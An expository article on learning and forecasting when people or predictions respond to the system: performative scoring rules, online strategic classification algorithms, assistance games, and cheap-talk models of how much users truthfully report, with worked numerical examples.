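A person who pays for forecasts usually wants honest ones. A scoring rule determines the forecaster's reward from the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if the forecaster expects the highest reward from reporting her true belief. The Brier score, for example, deducts the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.22 by saying 80%.

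This reasoning assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider forecasts that do affect the event. They call a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after she has made it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the forecast is p, the actual chance of a bank run is

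p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. But announcing that a run is certain gets the best score, even though the announcement is untrue and makes a run almost certain. Even among the honest forecasts, the Brier score gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, under which the bank will probably survive.

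Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, including some with only one fixed point. If the relation between forecast and outcome is a typical smooth curve, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100%. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most the forecaster's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the song example, the influence was 0.1 and the highest-scoring forecast was 75%, so the maximum error was 2.5 percentage points, which was also the actual error.

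In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated relations between forecast and outcome, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. These were toy problems, and real forecasters may have less influence on outcomes or know less about the influence they have. Still, the result shows that the error can be large enough to matter when influence is moderate.

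### Can a different reward restore honesty?

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make the error as small as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Under these rules, the stakes grow exponentially as the forecast rises. If each percentage point of forecast moves the event by half a point, and the forecast must be within one point of the truth, the penalty for a small misreport is about 65 times as large near two thirds as near one half. Halving the permitted error raises that factor to about 4,200. A human forecaster might then earn millions for one question and cents for another, and a model trained with such a rule might barely learn to predict probabilities near one half. Any rule that achieves this accuracy has the same drawback. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

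Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a similar negative result for proper scoring rules, but constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that also includes audits.

Another remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. As in the gym's retraining, it can treat the chance of the event as given while it improves its forecast, then repeat this with the new chance. If it converges, it ends at a fixed point. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on where the forecaster started. A stable forecast is therefore better than the performative optimum for a buyer who wants honesty. A prediction market has a similar effect if each trader has little influence on the price, because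 no trader can gain much by steering the event.

A forecaster can also avoid the problem by predicting what will happen under each possible response. A forecast of many Covid cases may lead a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few may lead it to do nothing, so cases rise. But a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response that it conditions on. A bank could deal with defaults caused by high interest rates by predicting the chance of repayment at each rate. Applicants who change their data would be harder to deal with, because they may do so in many ways that the bank doesn't record.

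Conditional forecasts have their own incentive problem, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. In a medical version of the example, one treatment cures half of patients, another cures a quarter, and a doctor chooses the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25, because the doctor chooses the first treatment, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the forecaster claims that the first treatment cures only 20%, the doctor chooses the second, so nobody tests the false forecast and the expected loss falls to 0.19.

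One solution is to pay the forecaster according to how well the patient does. This gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the better treatment, but any forecast that leads to the right choice earns the same, so the probabilities may still be wrong. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy, which must be worth less than the difference between the treatments, here 0.25. If a cure earns 1 and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, the forecaster earns 0.65 on average by being honest and 0.41 by lying. The doctor must know what she wants to achieve and roughly how much the treatments differ. The bonus ensures accuracy only for the treatment she chooses.

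The other solution is to stop rewarding forecasters for choosing easy questions. The Brier loss combines the error of the forecast with the unpredictability of the event, and the doctor can estimate the error alone. If she gives n patients the same treatment after a forecast f, and a share p̂ of them recover, she deducts

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in a small sample, and on average the result equals the squared error of the forecast. The formula needs at least two patients per treatment, so it doesn't work for a single event such as a run on one bank. It removes the reward for lying about the first treatment, but if no patient ever receives that treatment, a forecaster who says 20% earns the same as one who says 50%. The doctor can tell them apart only by sometimes giving patients the treatment with the lower forecast.

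## Can a system learn from users who respond to each model it deploys?

A lender that doesn't know how applicants will respond to a rule can deploy one, see what happens and adjust it. Online strategic classification models this as a game over many rounds. In each round:

1. The system publishes a classifier.
2. A user arrives with true features x and true label y, and changes her features to her best response.
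3. The system classifies the changed features, and then learns the true label.

The system never sees x. Offline training usually starts from a sample of unaltered data, but the system can't collect one here because users may arrive in any order, including the worst order for the system.

### Which regret should the system minimise?

Ordinary regret compares the system's mistakes with those that the best single classifier would have made on the same data. This is misleading when users respond, because a different classifier would have drawn different data. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, therefore measure Stackelberg regret. If r_t(h) is the response of user t to classifier h, and ℓ is the loss, it equals

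Σ ℓ(h_t, r_t(h_t)) − min over h of Σ ℓ(h, r_t(h)).

Ordinary regret has r_t(h_t) in both sums, as if users would have sent the same data whatever the system deployed.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) shows how much the two measures can differ. In its example, the system chooses between two classifiers, and the table gives the share of users each one misclassifies.

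| | Data from users responding to h₁ | Data from users responding to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by h₁ | 20% | 90% |
| Mistakes by h₂ | 5% | 25% |

When users respond to the deployed model, h₁ makes mistakes on 20% of them and h₂ on 25%, so the system should deploy h₁. But on the data that h₁ produces, h₂ appears better by 15 points, so a system that always deploys h₁ has high ordinary regret. A system that always deploys h₂ has none, because h₁ appears much worse on the data that h₂ produces. Three quarters of the users are qualified but fall just short of h₁'s boundary. They would take the small step across it if the system deployed h₁, but h₂ already accepts them where they are, so they don't move, and h₁ would wrongly reject them on that data.

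In this example, any method that drives one kind of average regret to zero keeps a constant average regret of the other kind. A standard online algorithm guarantees low ordinary regret, so it can settle on the worse classifier.

### What one response reveals about other classifiers

Chen and colleagues' own algorithm, Grinder, relies on a known limit to how far users can move. Suppose the classifier is a threshold on a single score, users can shift their score by at most 0.1, and the system observes a user's score as 0.5. Her true score is between 0.4 and 0.6, so under any other threshold her observed score would have been between 0.3 and 0.7. Any threshold below 0.3 would certainly have accepted her, and any above 0.7 would have rejected her. Once the system receives her true label, it can compute whether each of those thresholds would have classified her correctly, without having to try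 them.

With more features, each response still divides the possible linear classifiers into three regions in the same way: those certain to accept the user, those certain to reject the user, and those whose decision is unknown. Grinder cuts the regions into smaller ones as users arrive, and lowers a region's weight as its estimated mistakes add up. Each round, it draws a region at random, usually by weight but sometimes only by size, and deploys a random classifier from that region. Since it learns about some regions more often than others, it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it.

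Grinder's Stackelberg regret grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so running it for a hundred times as many rounds increases the regret only about tenfold. The bound also depends on the size of the smallest region. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) points out that an unfavourable sequence of users can make that region so small that the guarantee becomes useless.

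### When only spammers adapt

Some classifiers are accurate only if honest users also change their data. Dong and colleagues consider this undesirable for a spam filter, since legitimate senders would have to rewrite their messages to get through. In their model, only users whose true label is −1, such as spammers, change their data in response to the classifier. These users want the highest possible score, not just one above the threshold, so a small change to the classifier changes their response only slightly.

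Suppose a filter with weights w gives a message x the score w·x, and a spammer changes x to the x′ that maximizes w·x′ − ½‖x′ − x‖². The spammer's best response is to add w to x, which raises the score to w·x + ‖w‖². The hinge loss on spam is then max(0, 1 + w·x + ‖w‖²), which is convex in w. The loss on legitimate mail is also convex, so the whole problem is convex. If legitimate senders changed their messages too, their loss would contain −‖w‖² and could have several local minima, the same difficulty that aligned users caused in offline training.

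The result also holds for other convex costs that depend only on the change and are positive for every nonzero change, provided that multiplying the change by a positive factor multiplies the cost by that factor raised to a fixed power greater than 1. With a power of 3, for example, doubling a change multiplies its cost by eight. If the cost is the distance moved, each further step in the same direction adds a constant cost and a constant gain, so the spammer may always do better by moving farther and have no best response.

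Even with a convex loss, the system needs the slope of the loss to know how to adjust its filter's weights. It can calculate the slope from a legitimate message. For spam, it can observe only the loss of the filter it deployed, because it doesn't know how the spammer would have responded to a slightly different one. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a small random change to the weights each round and estimates the slope from the resulting losses. This estimate is noisy, and regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4) when a fixed share of users are spammers, compared with √T when there are none. The extra regret is proportional to the fourth root of the spammers' share, so reducing that share from 16% to 1% only halves the extra regret.

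### Why the perceptron can go round in circles

Loan applicants usually care only about being approved, so a tiny change in the rule can make someone start or stop changing her data. This can make the perceptron, a classic algorithm for learning a linear classifier, fail. The perceptron keeps a weight vector w and accepts a user with features x if w·x is at least 0. It adds x to w after wrongly rejecting a user and subtracts x after wrongly accepting one. If some linear classifier separates the true data with a margin m, and nobody's feature vector is longer than R, the perceptron makes at most (R/m)² mistakes on users who don't change their data.

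Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *The Strategic Perceptron*, give an example with three users, each willing to move up to 0.5.

| User | True position | True label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| B | (0, −1) | +1 |
| C | (−0.5, −1) | −1 |

The system starts with w = (0, 0), wrongly accepts A, and changes its weights to (1, 0). It then correctly accepts B. But C moves to (0, −1), where B is, so the system wrongly accepts her. It subtracts that position from its weights and gets (1, 1). B is now 0.71 from the boundary, too far to move, so the system wrongly rejects her, adds her position back and returns to (1, 0). If B and C keep arriving in turn, the system is wrong every time, even though the weights (1, 0.5) would classify all three users correctly after they respond.

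The repaired algorithm raises the threshold by the distance users can move. In the example, this ends the cycle after the first mistake. With weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, B moves to (0.5, −1) and gets accepted, while C is too far away to try.

In general, the system also has to correct for movement when it learns from a mistake. Anyone within reach of the threshold moves exactly onto it, so a user who appears there may have started up to 0.5 further back. If she is unqualified, the algorithm subtracts the point 0.5 behind her instead of the point it saw. This substitute is always on the correct side of the ideal classifier, so each correction brings the weights closer to the ideal. If users can move up to α, the number of mistakes is at most ((R + α)/m)². The paper assumes α ≤ R, so this is at most four times the ordinary bound. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a version that estimates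 α while it learns.

A user who is rejected has no reason to have changed her data, so the system receives her true data. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) uses this in a perceptron algorithm that selects which users' labels to request.

### Counting a user's possible moves

Many changes an applicant might make, such as opening a credit card, closing an account or obtaining a certificate, can't be measured as distances. In a manipulation graph, each possible profile is a point, and a line connects two profiles if a user can switch from one to the other. Δ is the largest number of alternatives that any profile has.

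*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) uses such graphs to show why majority voting fails when users respond. Suppose the system has a list of candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. If users don't respond, the system can follow the majority of the candidates and remove those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so the system makes at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 candidates.

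Now suppose that applicants can obtain any one of ten certificates, and that each of ten candidate classifiers accepts the holders of a different one. The system follows the majority vote of the candidates. A qualified applicant arrives without a certificate. Any certificate would win her only one vote out of ten, so she doesn't get one, and the system wrongly rejects her. But each candidate, deployed alone, would have correctly accepted her, because she would have obtained the certificate it required. The system therefore can't rule out any candidate, and it repeats the mistake with every such applicant.

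The system can fix this by accepting a profile if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it, which here is one twelfth. It then accepts all ten certificates. If it wrongly accepts someone, it removes every candidate that accepts the profile it saw. If it wrongly rejects someone, she hasn't moved, so it removes every candidate that accepts none of the profiles within her reach. Either way it removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes when it starts with N candidates. For 1,000 candidates and ten possible moves, the limit is 82 mistakes instead of 9.

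No deterministic method can avoid this dependence on Δ. Ahmadi and colleagues construct cases where any such method makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes even though one candidate is perfect. When no candidate is perfect, the method can make Δ times as many mistakes as the best candidate.

### What randomness adds

The worst-case sequence of users exploits the predictability of a deterministic system. Drawing the classifier at random helps only if the system reveals which one it drew before users respond. If users know only the probabilities, the system may still make Δ/2 times as many mistakes as the best candidate classifier. If they see the actual classifier, the system's average regret can shrink to zero. The random draw makes it harder to pick a user the system will misclassify, and revealing the classifier lets a qualified user make the change that gets her accepted.

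The system can also learn users' true features by accepting everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds, when nobody has a reason to change their features. Ahmadi and colleagues use such rounds to limit regret to about T^(3/4) over T rounds, even when the choice of users depends on earlier rounds. Hutton and colleagues improve on this by also learning from rejected users, whose features are also true.

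The method for a list that contains a perfect candidate shows why the mixture works. If only a few of the remaining candidates are wrong about the next user, one drawn at random will probably be right. If many are wrong, accepting everyone reveals her true features and lets the system remove a large part of the list. The system doesn't know in advance which case it faces, so it mixes the two actions.

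The table gives their rates, up to constant factors, for T rounds and N candidates. The Littlestone dimension d is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case when users don't respond and a perfect candidate exists.

| Situation | Achievable | No method can beat |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect candidate exists (expected mistakes) | min{√(T d log Δ), d Δ log Δ} | min{√(T d), d Δ} |
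| No perfect candidate, any classifier allowed (expected regret) | √(T log N) | √(T log N) |
| No perfect candidate, only the N candidates allowed (expected regret) | √(T log N) + N log(NT) | min{√(T log N) + N, √(T N log N)} |

When a perfect candidate exists, randomness helps mainly in short runs. With d = 1 and Δ = 100, its advantage over deterministic methods largely disappears after about 10,000 rounds. When no candidate is perfect, randomness helps much more, because it achieves a rate of √(T log N), which is also the best possible rate for users who don't respond at all.

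To reach this rate, the system must sometimes accept everyone. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 rounds, it would accept everyone in about 2.6% of rounds. A lender might tolerate that, but a surgeon selecting patients probably would not. The system also needs information about which changes users can make. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without this information, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

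### Users who accept a loss now

All these methods assume that each user cares only about the current round, but a user who expects to return may prefer to mislead the system. Suppose a buyer values a daily delivery at 100, and the seller raises the price after each sale and lowers it after each refusal. At a price of 60, the buyer would gain 40 by buying, but she may refuse for a few days to pay less for months.

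*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) models a user's patience with a discount factor γ. A gain in the next round is worth γ times as much to her as the same gain now, for example because she may not return. The paper's remedy is to delay the system's reaction. If nothing she does affects the system for D rounds, and she can gain at most 1 per round, then misleading it is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to her, so she won't give up more than that now to do it.

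To keep the user's sacrifice below 0.01, the formula gives a delay of 70 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 922 rounds for γ = 0.99. The system then needs a learning algorithm that tolerates these small departures from best responses.

Running D copies of the algorithm in rotation is a simple way to create the delay, since each copy learns from only one round in D, but this can multiply regret by D. Updating in batches is often more efficient. With batching, users' patience adds only a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithms, to a pricing regret that grows as √T. For strategic classification, the regret bound grows as T^(3/4) and is multiplied by the fourth root of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound by a factor of about 1.8.

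### Who moves first?

The speed of learning can also determine who leads. If the seller fixes a price for a year, the buyer does best to accept anything below 100, so the seller can charge 99. If the seller recalculates the price every day while the buyer keeps refusing anything above 50, the seller does best to charge 50. The buyer then in effect moves first, even though the seller names the price, and the seller regains the lead by reacting more slowly.

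If a spam filter retrains every hour and spammers change their methods once a month, the spammers may be leading and the filter following. A single loan applicant among thousands can't lead, because her behaviour barely affects the lender's next model. Users can lead only if they act together or deal with the system repeatedly.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) as part of the evidence that differences in adaptation matter. When one party's learning is more stable than the other's, play can converge to the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game, provided this equilibrium is easy enough to compute.

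### An assistant that shares the user's goals

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues apply the same idea to a person and an assistant with identical goals. In each round of an assistance game, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward. Assistance regret compares their total reward with that of the best pair of fixed policies, one that sets the person's action for each preference and one that sets the assistant's response to each action.

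Learning is hard even when the person and the assistant share a goal, because they must also develop a common language. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each party, there are 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Finding the best pair is hard even for someone who chooses both policies. If the person has only five signals, the assistant can give at most five different responses, so they must choose the five that together serve the most preferences. Unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward.

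Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reach that 63%, with a shortfall that grows only as T^(3/4). The person changes her policy rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly each time she does. If the two agree in advance on a code she can use to announce a new policy, the shortfall grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

These guarantees allow preferences to change from round to round, but the changes must not depend on what the person and the assistant do. Suppose the person wants tea, coffee or juice but has only two gestures, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for bringing the right drink. If the assistant would probably read one gesture as tea and the other as coffee, it will understand a wish for juice at most half the time. An opponent who knows the probabilities behind both parties' choices can always pick a preference with a success rate this low, so over 600 rounds they earn at most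 300 on average. A code for the two most frequent preferences would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds, earning at least 400. The gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

With three drinks, the pair could still meet the 63% standard, since 63% of 400 is about 253. With five or more preferences and one signal too few, the same argument shows that the pair can't meet even that standard. This is a worst case, since real preferences are unlikely to change in the most damaging way every time. But an assistant whose suggestions influence what a person wants next can't rely on guarantees that assume preferences are fixed in advance.

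## How much will users tell a system whose goals differ from theirs?

A loan applicant usually has to spend money or effort to look creditworthy, which limits how much she will do. But users can change much of what they tell a system, such as a stated budget, a star rating or a questionnaire answer, without spending either, and the system often can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both parties want the same outcome, there is an equilibrium in which the sender tells the whole truth. If their interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both parties the same payoffs as if the receiver ignored the messages. Sobel and Crawford analyzed the cases in between.

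### Why exact honesty breaks down

Suppose each new student on a language-learning app reports her level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the app then sets the difficulty of her lessons. The app does best when the difficulty equals her true level. She is ambitious and wants lessons 0.05 harder than that, so the goal gap b is 0.05. Both do badly if a beginner gets advanced lessons. As before, each party's loss is the squared distance between the chosen value and its own ideal. The app's only other information is that students' levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

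If the app takes reports literally, a student at 0.50 will report 0.55. If its designers correct for this by subtracting 0.05 from every report, she will report 0.60. The same problem arises with any code that would reveal every student's exact level, because a student at 0.50 can send whatever a student at 0.55 would send, and she prefers the result.

Students suffer from this too. If they all told the truth and the app believed them, each would have a loss of 0.0025, compared with an average of about 0.086 if the app ignored them and set every difficulty at 0.5. But a student can't prove that she is telling the truth, so the app has no reason to rely on her exact number.

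### Three honest answers

Vague reports can be honest because they don't let users exaggerate slightly. Suppose the app offers three answers, each standing for a range, and sets the difficulty at the midpoint of the range the user picks.

| Answer | True level | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Intermediate | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| Advanced | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

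A student at 0.30 wants a difficulty of 0.35. If she answers honestly, she gets 0.30. She can get harder lessons only by claiming to be advanced, which would overshoot by 0.38. A student at 0.133, on the border between the first two ranges, wants 0.183. This is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.300, so she is indifferent between the two answers. Anyone below her prefers to say "beginner", and anyone slightly above her prefers "intermediate". At the other border, a student at 0.467 wants 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.300 and 0.733.

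Each range has to be wider than the one below it. A student on the border between two ranges wants a value b above the border. She is indifferent between reporting the two ranges only if the upper midpoint is 2b further from the border than the lower one. Each midpoint is half a range from the border, so the upper range must be 4b wider, or 0.2 in this example. Four ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, so at most three fit. The app learns most about students who report a low level, because few others want to be taken for beginners.

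Aryal and colleagues give the general formula for values spread evenly from 0 to 1. With n ranges, the i-th cut is at

i/n − 2b·i(n − i),

and n can be any whole number for which 2b·n(n − 1) is less than 1.

### When reports stop carrying information

For several goal gaps, the table shows the largest number of ranges and how much the reports reduce the system's expected loss compared with no reports.

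| Goal gap b | Ranges | Reduction in the system's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Reports carry information only if the gap b is below 0.25. Suppose a student's level is 0. If she admits it, she gets a difficulty of about 0. If she claims any other level, she gets about 0.5, the average of all the other levels. Her ideal difficulty is b, so she admits her level only if b is closer to 0 than to 0.5. Once b reaches 0.25, even the weakest student no longer gains by admitting her level, and the app can learn nothing from any student's report.

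A gap below 1/4 makes useful reports possible but doesn't guarantee them. There is always an equilibrium in which users' reports carry no information and the system ignores them, and there are often others with fewer ranges than the maximum. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most ranges is best on average for both parties before the user learns her value. Once she knows it, she may prefer fewer ranges. For example, a student at 0.46 wants 0.51 but gets 0.30 when there are three ranges. With two ranges, divided at 0.4, she would get 0.70, which is slightly closer to what she wants.

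### Do people and algorithms talk in ranges?

In laboratory experiments, people reveal more than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) found that senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Most such experiments restrict what senders can say, which might itself encourage exaggeration. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* therefore tested free-text messages and found that people still exaggerated and still revealed more than the theory predicts.

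*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models as senders. The study gave each model a true value between 0 and 1, told it that it would score best if the receiver chose a number higher than the true value by b, and had it write a message. The models rarely used ranges and mostly reported the true value plus b. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who has seen enough messages can subtract b and recover the true value, so the models gained nothing by adding it. On a measure of information from 0 (useless messages) to 1 (full disclosure), the models averaged 0.82 when b was 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the best equilibrium.

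Telling the models to maximise their own score made almost no difference. But when the prompt also revealed how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. Models without reasoning almost never did. So some models could play the equilibrium strategy but didn't do so unprompted.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a sender that learns by trial and error. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of how well each message works for each true value, and mostly sends the best one. The researchers prove that it never settles on an equilibrium unless the gap is very small. In simulations with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, it used one message for all the highest values. Below these, it learned to describe each value with the message for a slightly higher one, so the meanings of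 the messages kept rotating. Both parties still did better than in the best equilibrium. This result depends on a receiver who always knows what the messages currently mean, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would learn less.

The three ranges are thus a poor forecast of what inexperienced users will say. They describe how much users truthfully reveal once they have learned to exaggerate and the system has learned to correct for it.

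### A whole dataset as a message

Aryal and colleagues apply this reasoning to training data. The system's ideal model is the one that best fits the user's real dataset, and hers differs from it by b. Since b is known, the system infers which real datasets could have led her to submit the one she did, and deploys the model that is best on average across them, rather than simply fitting a model to her submission.

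The user's dataset affects what the system deploys only through the range its best-fitting model falls in. Suppose the model has a single weight between 0 and 1, b is 0.05, and her real data support a weight of 0.6. The system deploys 0.733 for any dataset with a best fit between 0.467 and 1, so her real dataset works as well as any other in that range.

The paper mainly addresses bias on the system's side, where the same calculation applies. Requiring companies to remove bias from their systems conflicts with the companies' interests, so Aryal and colleagues look for something users can do on their own. For m possible models, their algorithm finds the best stable set of ranges in time proportional to m³.

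### Directions of agreement and conflict

Most models have many weights, and the user and the system may disagree about only some aspects of them. Suppose a loan formula has one weight for income and one for credit score. The user's data support weights of 0.6 for income and 0.4 for credit score, but she wants both to be 0.1 higher. She and the system disagree about the average of the two weights, since the system's ideal is 0.5 and hers is 0.6. They agree that the income weight should be 0.2 higher than the credit score weight. She can therefore report the difference exactly and be vague only about the average.

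Lying about the difference would only hurt her. Her loss is the squared distance between the deployed weights and her ideal ones, which by Pythagoras' theorem splits into a part for the average and a part for the difference. A false difference increases the second part and leaves the first unchanged. With thousands of weights, the goal gap is a vector, and the parties disagree only along its direction. Aryal and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which the user reports ranges along that direction and exact values for everything else. The ranges are the same as for a single value with a goal gap equal to the vector's length, here 0.14.

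The proof requires that the system learn nothing about the direction of conflict from what the user reveals about the directions of agreement. If users whose data support a large difference also tended to have a high average, an exact report of the difference would change the average the system expects. The ranges would then no longer be stable, and the user might gain by misreporting the difference. Even two weights that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1 violate this condition, because a difference of 1 is possible only if the average is 0.5.

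More dimensions can also make some useful communication possible when the gap is large. If the possible models form a round cloud, such as a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, the user can tell the system which half of the cloud her model is in, however large the gap is, as long as the dividing line runs parallel to the arrow.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found some support for this idea among people. In their games, two senders advised one receiver, and each sender could be honest about a different dimension without hurting their own interests. Receivers learned more from two senders than from one, and how much they learned depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched theirs on a given dimension.

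Aryal and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary distributions of possible models, finding the user's best reports is NP-hard with three or more dimensions. The proof uses k-means clustering, the problem of dividing points into at most k groups so that each point is close to the centre of its group. All the points lie in a plane and the conflict runs at right angles to it, so user and system agree about every difference between the points. If the user could send any number of different reports, she would reveal the exact point. The problem is hard because the theorem limits her to k reports, so the theorem doesn't show that it is hard without that limit.

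### Tests on loan, school and census data

Aryal and colleagues tested their algorithms on four datasets, which covered credit approvals, school admissions, census incomes and loans from the lender Prosper. On each dataset they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network. The models had between 47 and 6,443 weights. They ran 12 trials for each combination of dataset and model, using four sizes of gap between the user's and the system's goals, from 0.005 to 0.10, and three ways of splitting the data. They chose the direction of the conflict at random.

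A second set of trials held the gap at 0.05 and added noise, as if the system had trained on a slightly distorted version of the report. Noise changes the best strategy because the system can no longer tell neighbouring reports apart. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is either 0.8 or 0.9, and b is 0.03. The user reports 1 for the higher value and 0.28 for the lower one, so that the noise rarely hides the difference. The numbers serve only as signals from which the system infers the true value.

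The table gives the user's average gain in thousandths of a unit of utility, the spread of that gain across trials, and the share of trials in which she gained.

| Model and data | Gain without noise | Win rate | Gain with noise | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, credit | 21.1 ± 19.2 | 1.00 | 5.9 ± 6.5 | 0.88 |
| Linear, school | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Linear, census | 0.6 ± 4.0 | 0.67 | −3.3 ± 3.8 | 0.00 |
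| Linear, Prosper | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Network, credit | 3.0 ± 7.8 | 0.75 | 4.4 ± 6.2 | 0.88 |
| Network, school | 6.0 ± 10.1 | 0.75 | 4.7 ± 11.6 | 0.50 |
| Network, census | 4.1 ± 9.3 | 0.67 | −11.2 ± 21.3 | 0.12 |
| Network, Prosper | 23.3 ± 30.1 | 0.83 | 59.9 ± 273.4 | 0.50 |

Without noise, every average gain was positive, but the spread was larger than the gain in seven of the eight rows. With noise, users lost on the census data with both models. The paper reports 12 trials with noise, but win rates of 0.88 and 0.12 fit eight trials better.

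The census losses probably arose because the data violated the independence condition. Aryal and colleagues checked whether any possible user could gain by departing from the reports the algorithm chose. The reports passed this check exactly in only about half of the trials without noise. The worst failure was on the census data, where a user could have reduced her squared distance from her ideal by 28.7, while the squared goal gap never exceeded 0.01.

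All these gains are relative to a system that ignores the report and uses only its prior, the probabilities it assigned to the possible models beforehand. Even against this weak baseline, the theory guarantees a gain only on average. In the app example, a student at 0.45 wants 0.50, which she would get if the app ignored all reports, but with three ranges she gets 0.30.

The experiments don't compare the strategy with truthful reporting. Without noise, the theory gives no reason to expect a difference if the system interprets reports as ranges, because the user's real dataset already falls in the right range. If the system instead trains on whatever it receives, as most software does, a truthful user's loss is the square of the gap between her goal and the system's. A user willing to alter her data could submit a dataset whose best fit is her own ideal, and lose nothing. The gains in the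 table therefore come from the system taking reports into account, and aren't evidence that users benefit from disguising their data.

### What if the system misjudges the user?

In the model, both sides know the goal gap and the prior. In the experiments, Aryal and colleagues estimated the prior by resampling the data 50 times and retraining each time. A real system that hasn't seen a user's data can't do this. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might have only a partial estimate from past interactions, and that users may hold different beliefs about the system.

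A mistaken prior can lead a system to misjudge whether communication is possible at all. The threshold of 1/4 applies when levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If frequency rose in proportion to the level, the threshold would be 1/3. If frequency instead fell steadily to zero at the highest level, the threshold would be 1/6. In that last case, an app with a goal gap of 0.2 that wrongly assumed an even spread could predict useful answers from students who had no reason to give any.

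Misjudging the gap can help the system for a while. Suppose the app's designers believe that b is 0.05 and offer the three answers above, but students want lessons 0.1 harder than their level. Students then call themselves intermediate from a level of 0.083 and advanced from 0.417. The app's expected loss is 0.021, compared with 0.031 in the best equilibrium for a gap of 0.1, which has only two ranges.

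This advantage disappears if the app learns from experience. It will find that students who say they are advanced average 0.708, not 0.733, and will make their lessons easier. Other students will then have more reason to claim to be advanced, and three ranges can't remain stable with a gap of 0.1. The app would do better to commit to its original answers, but the receiver in a cheap-talk game can't commit.

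## Can rules make truthful reporting the user's best choice?

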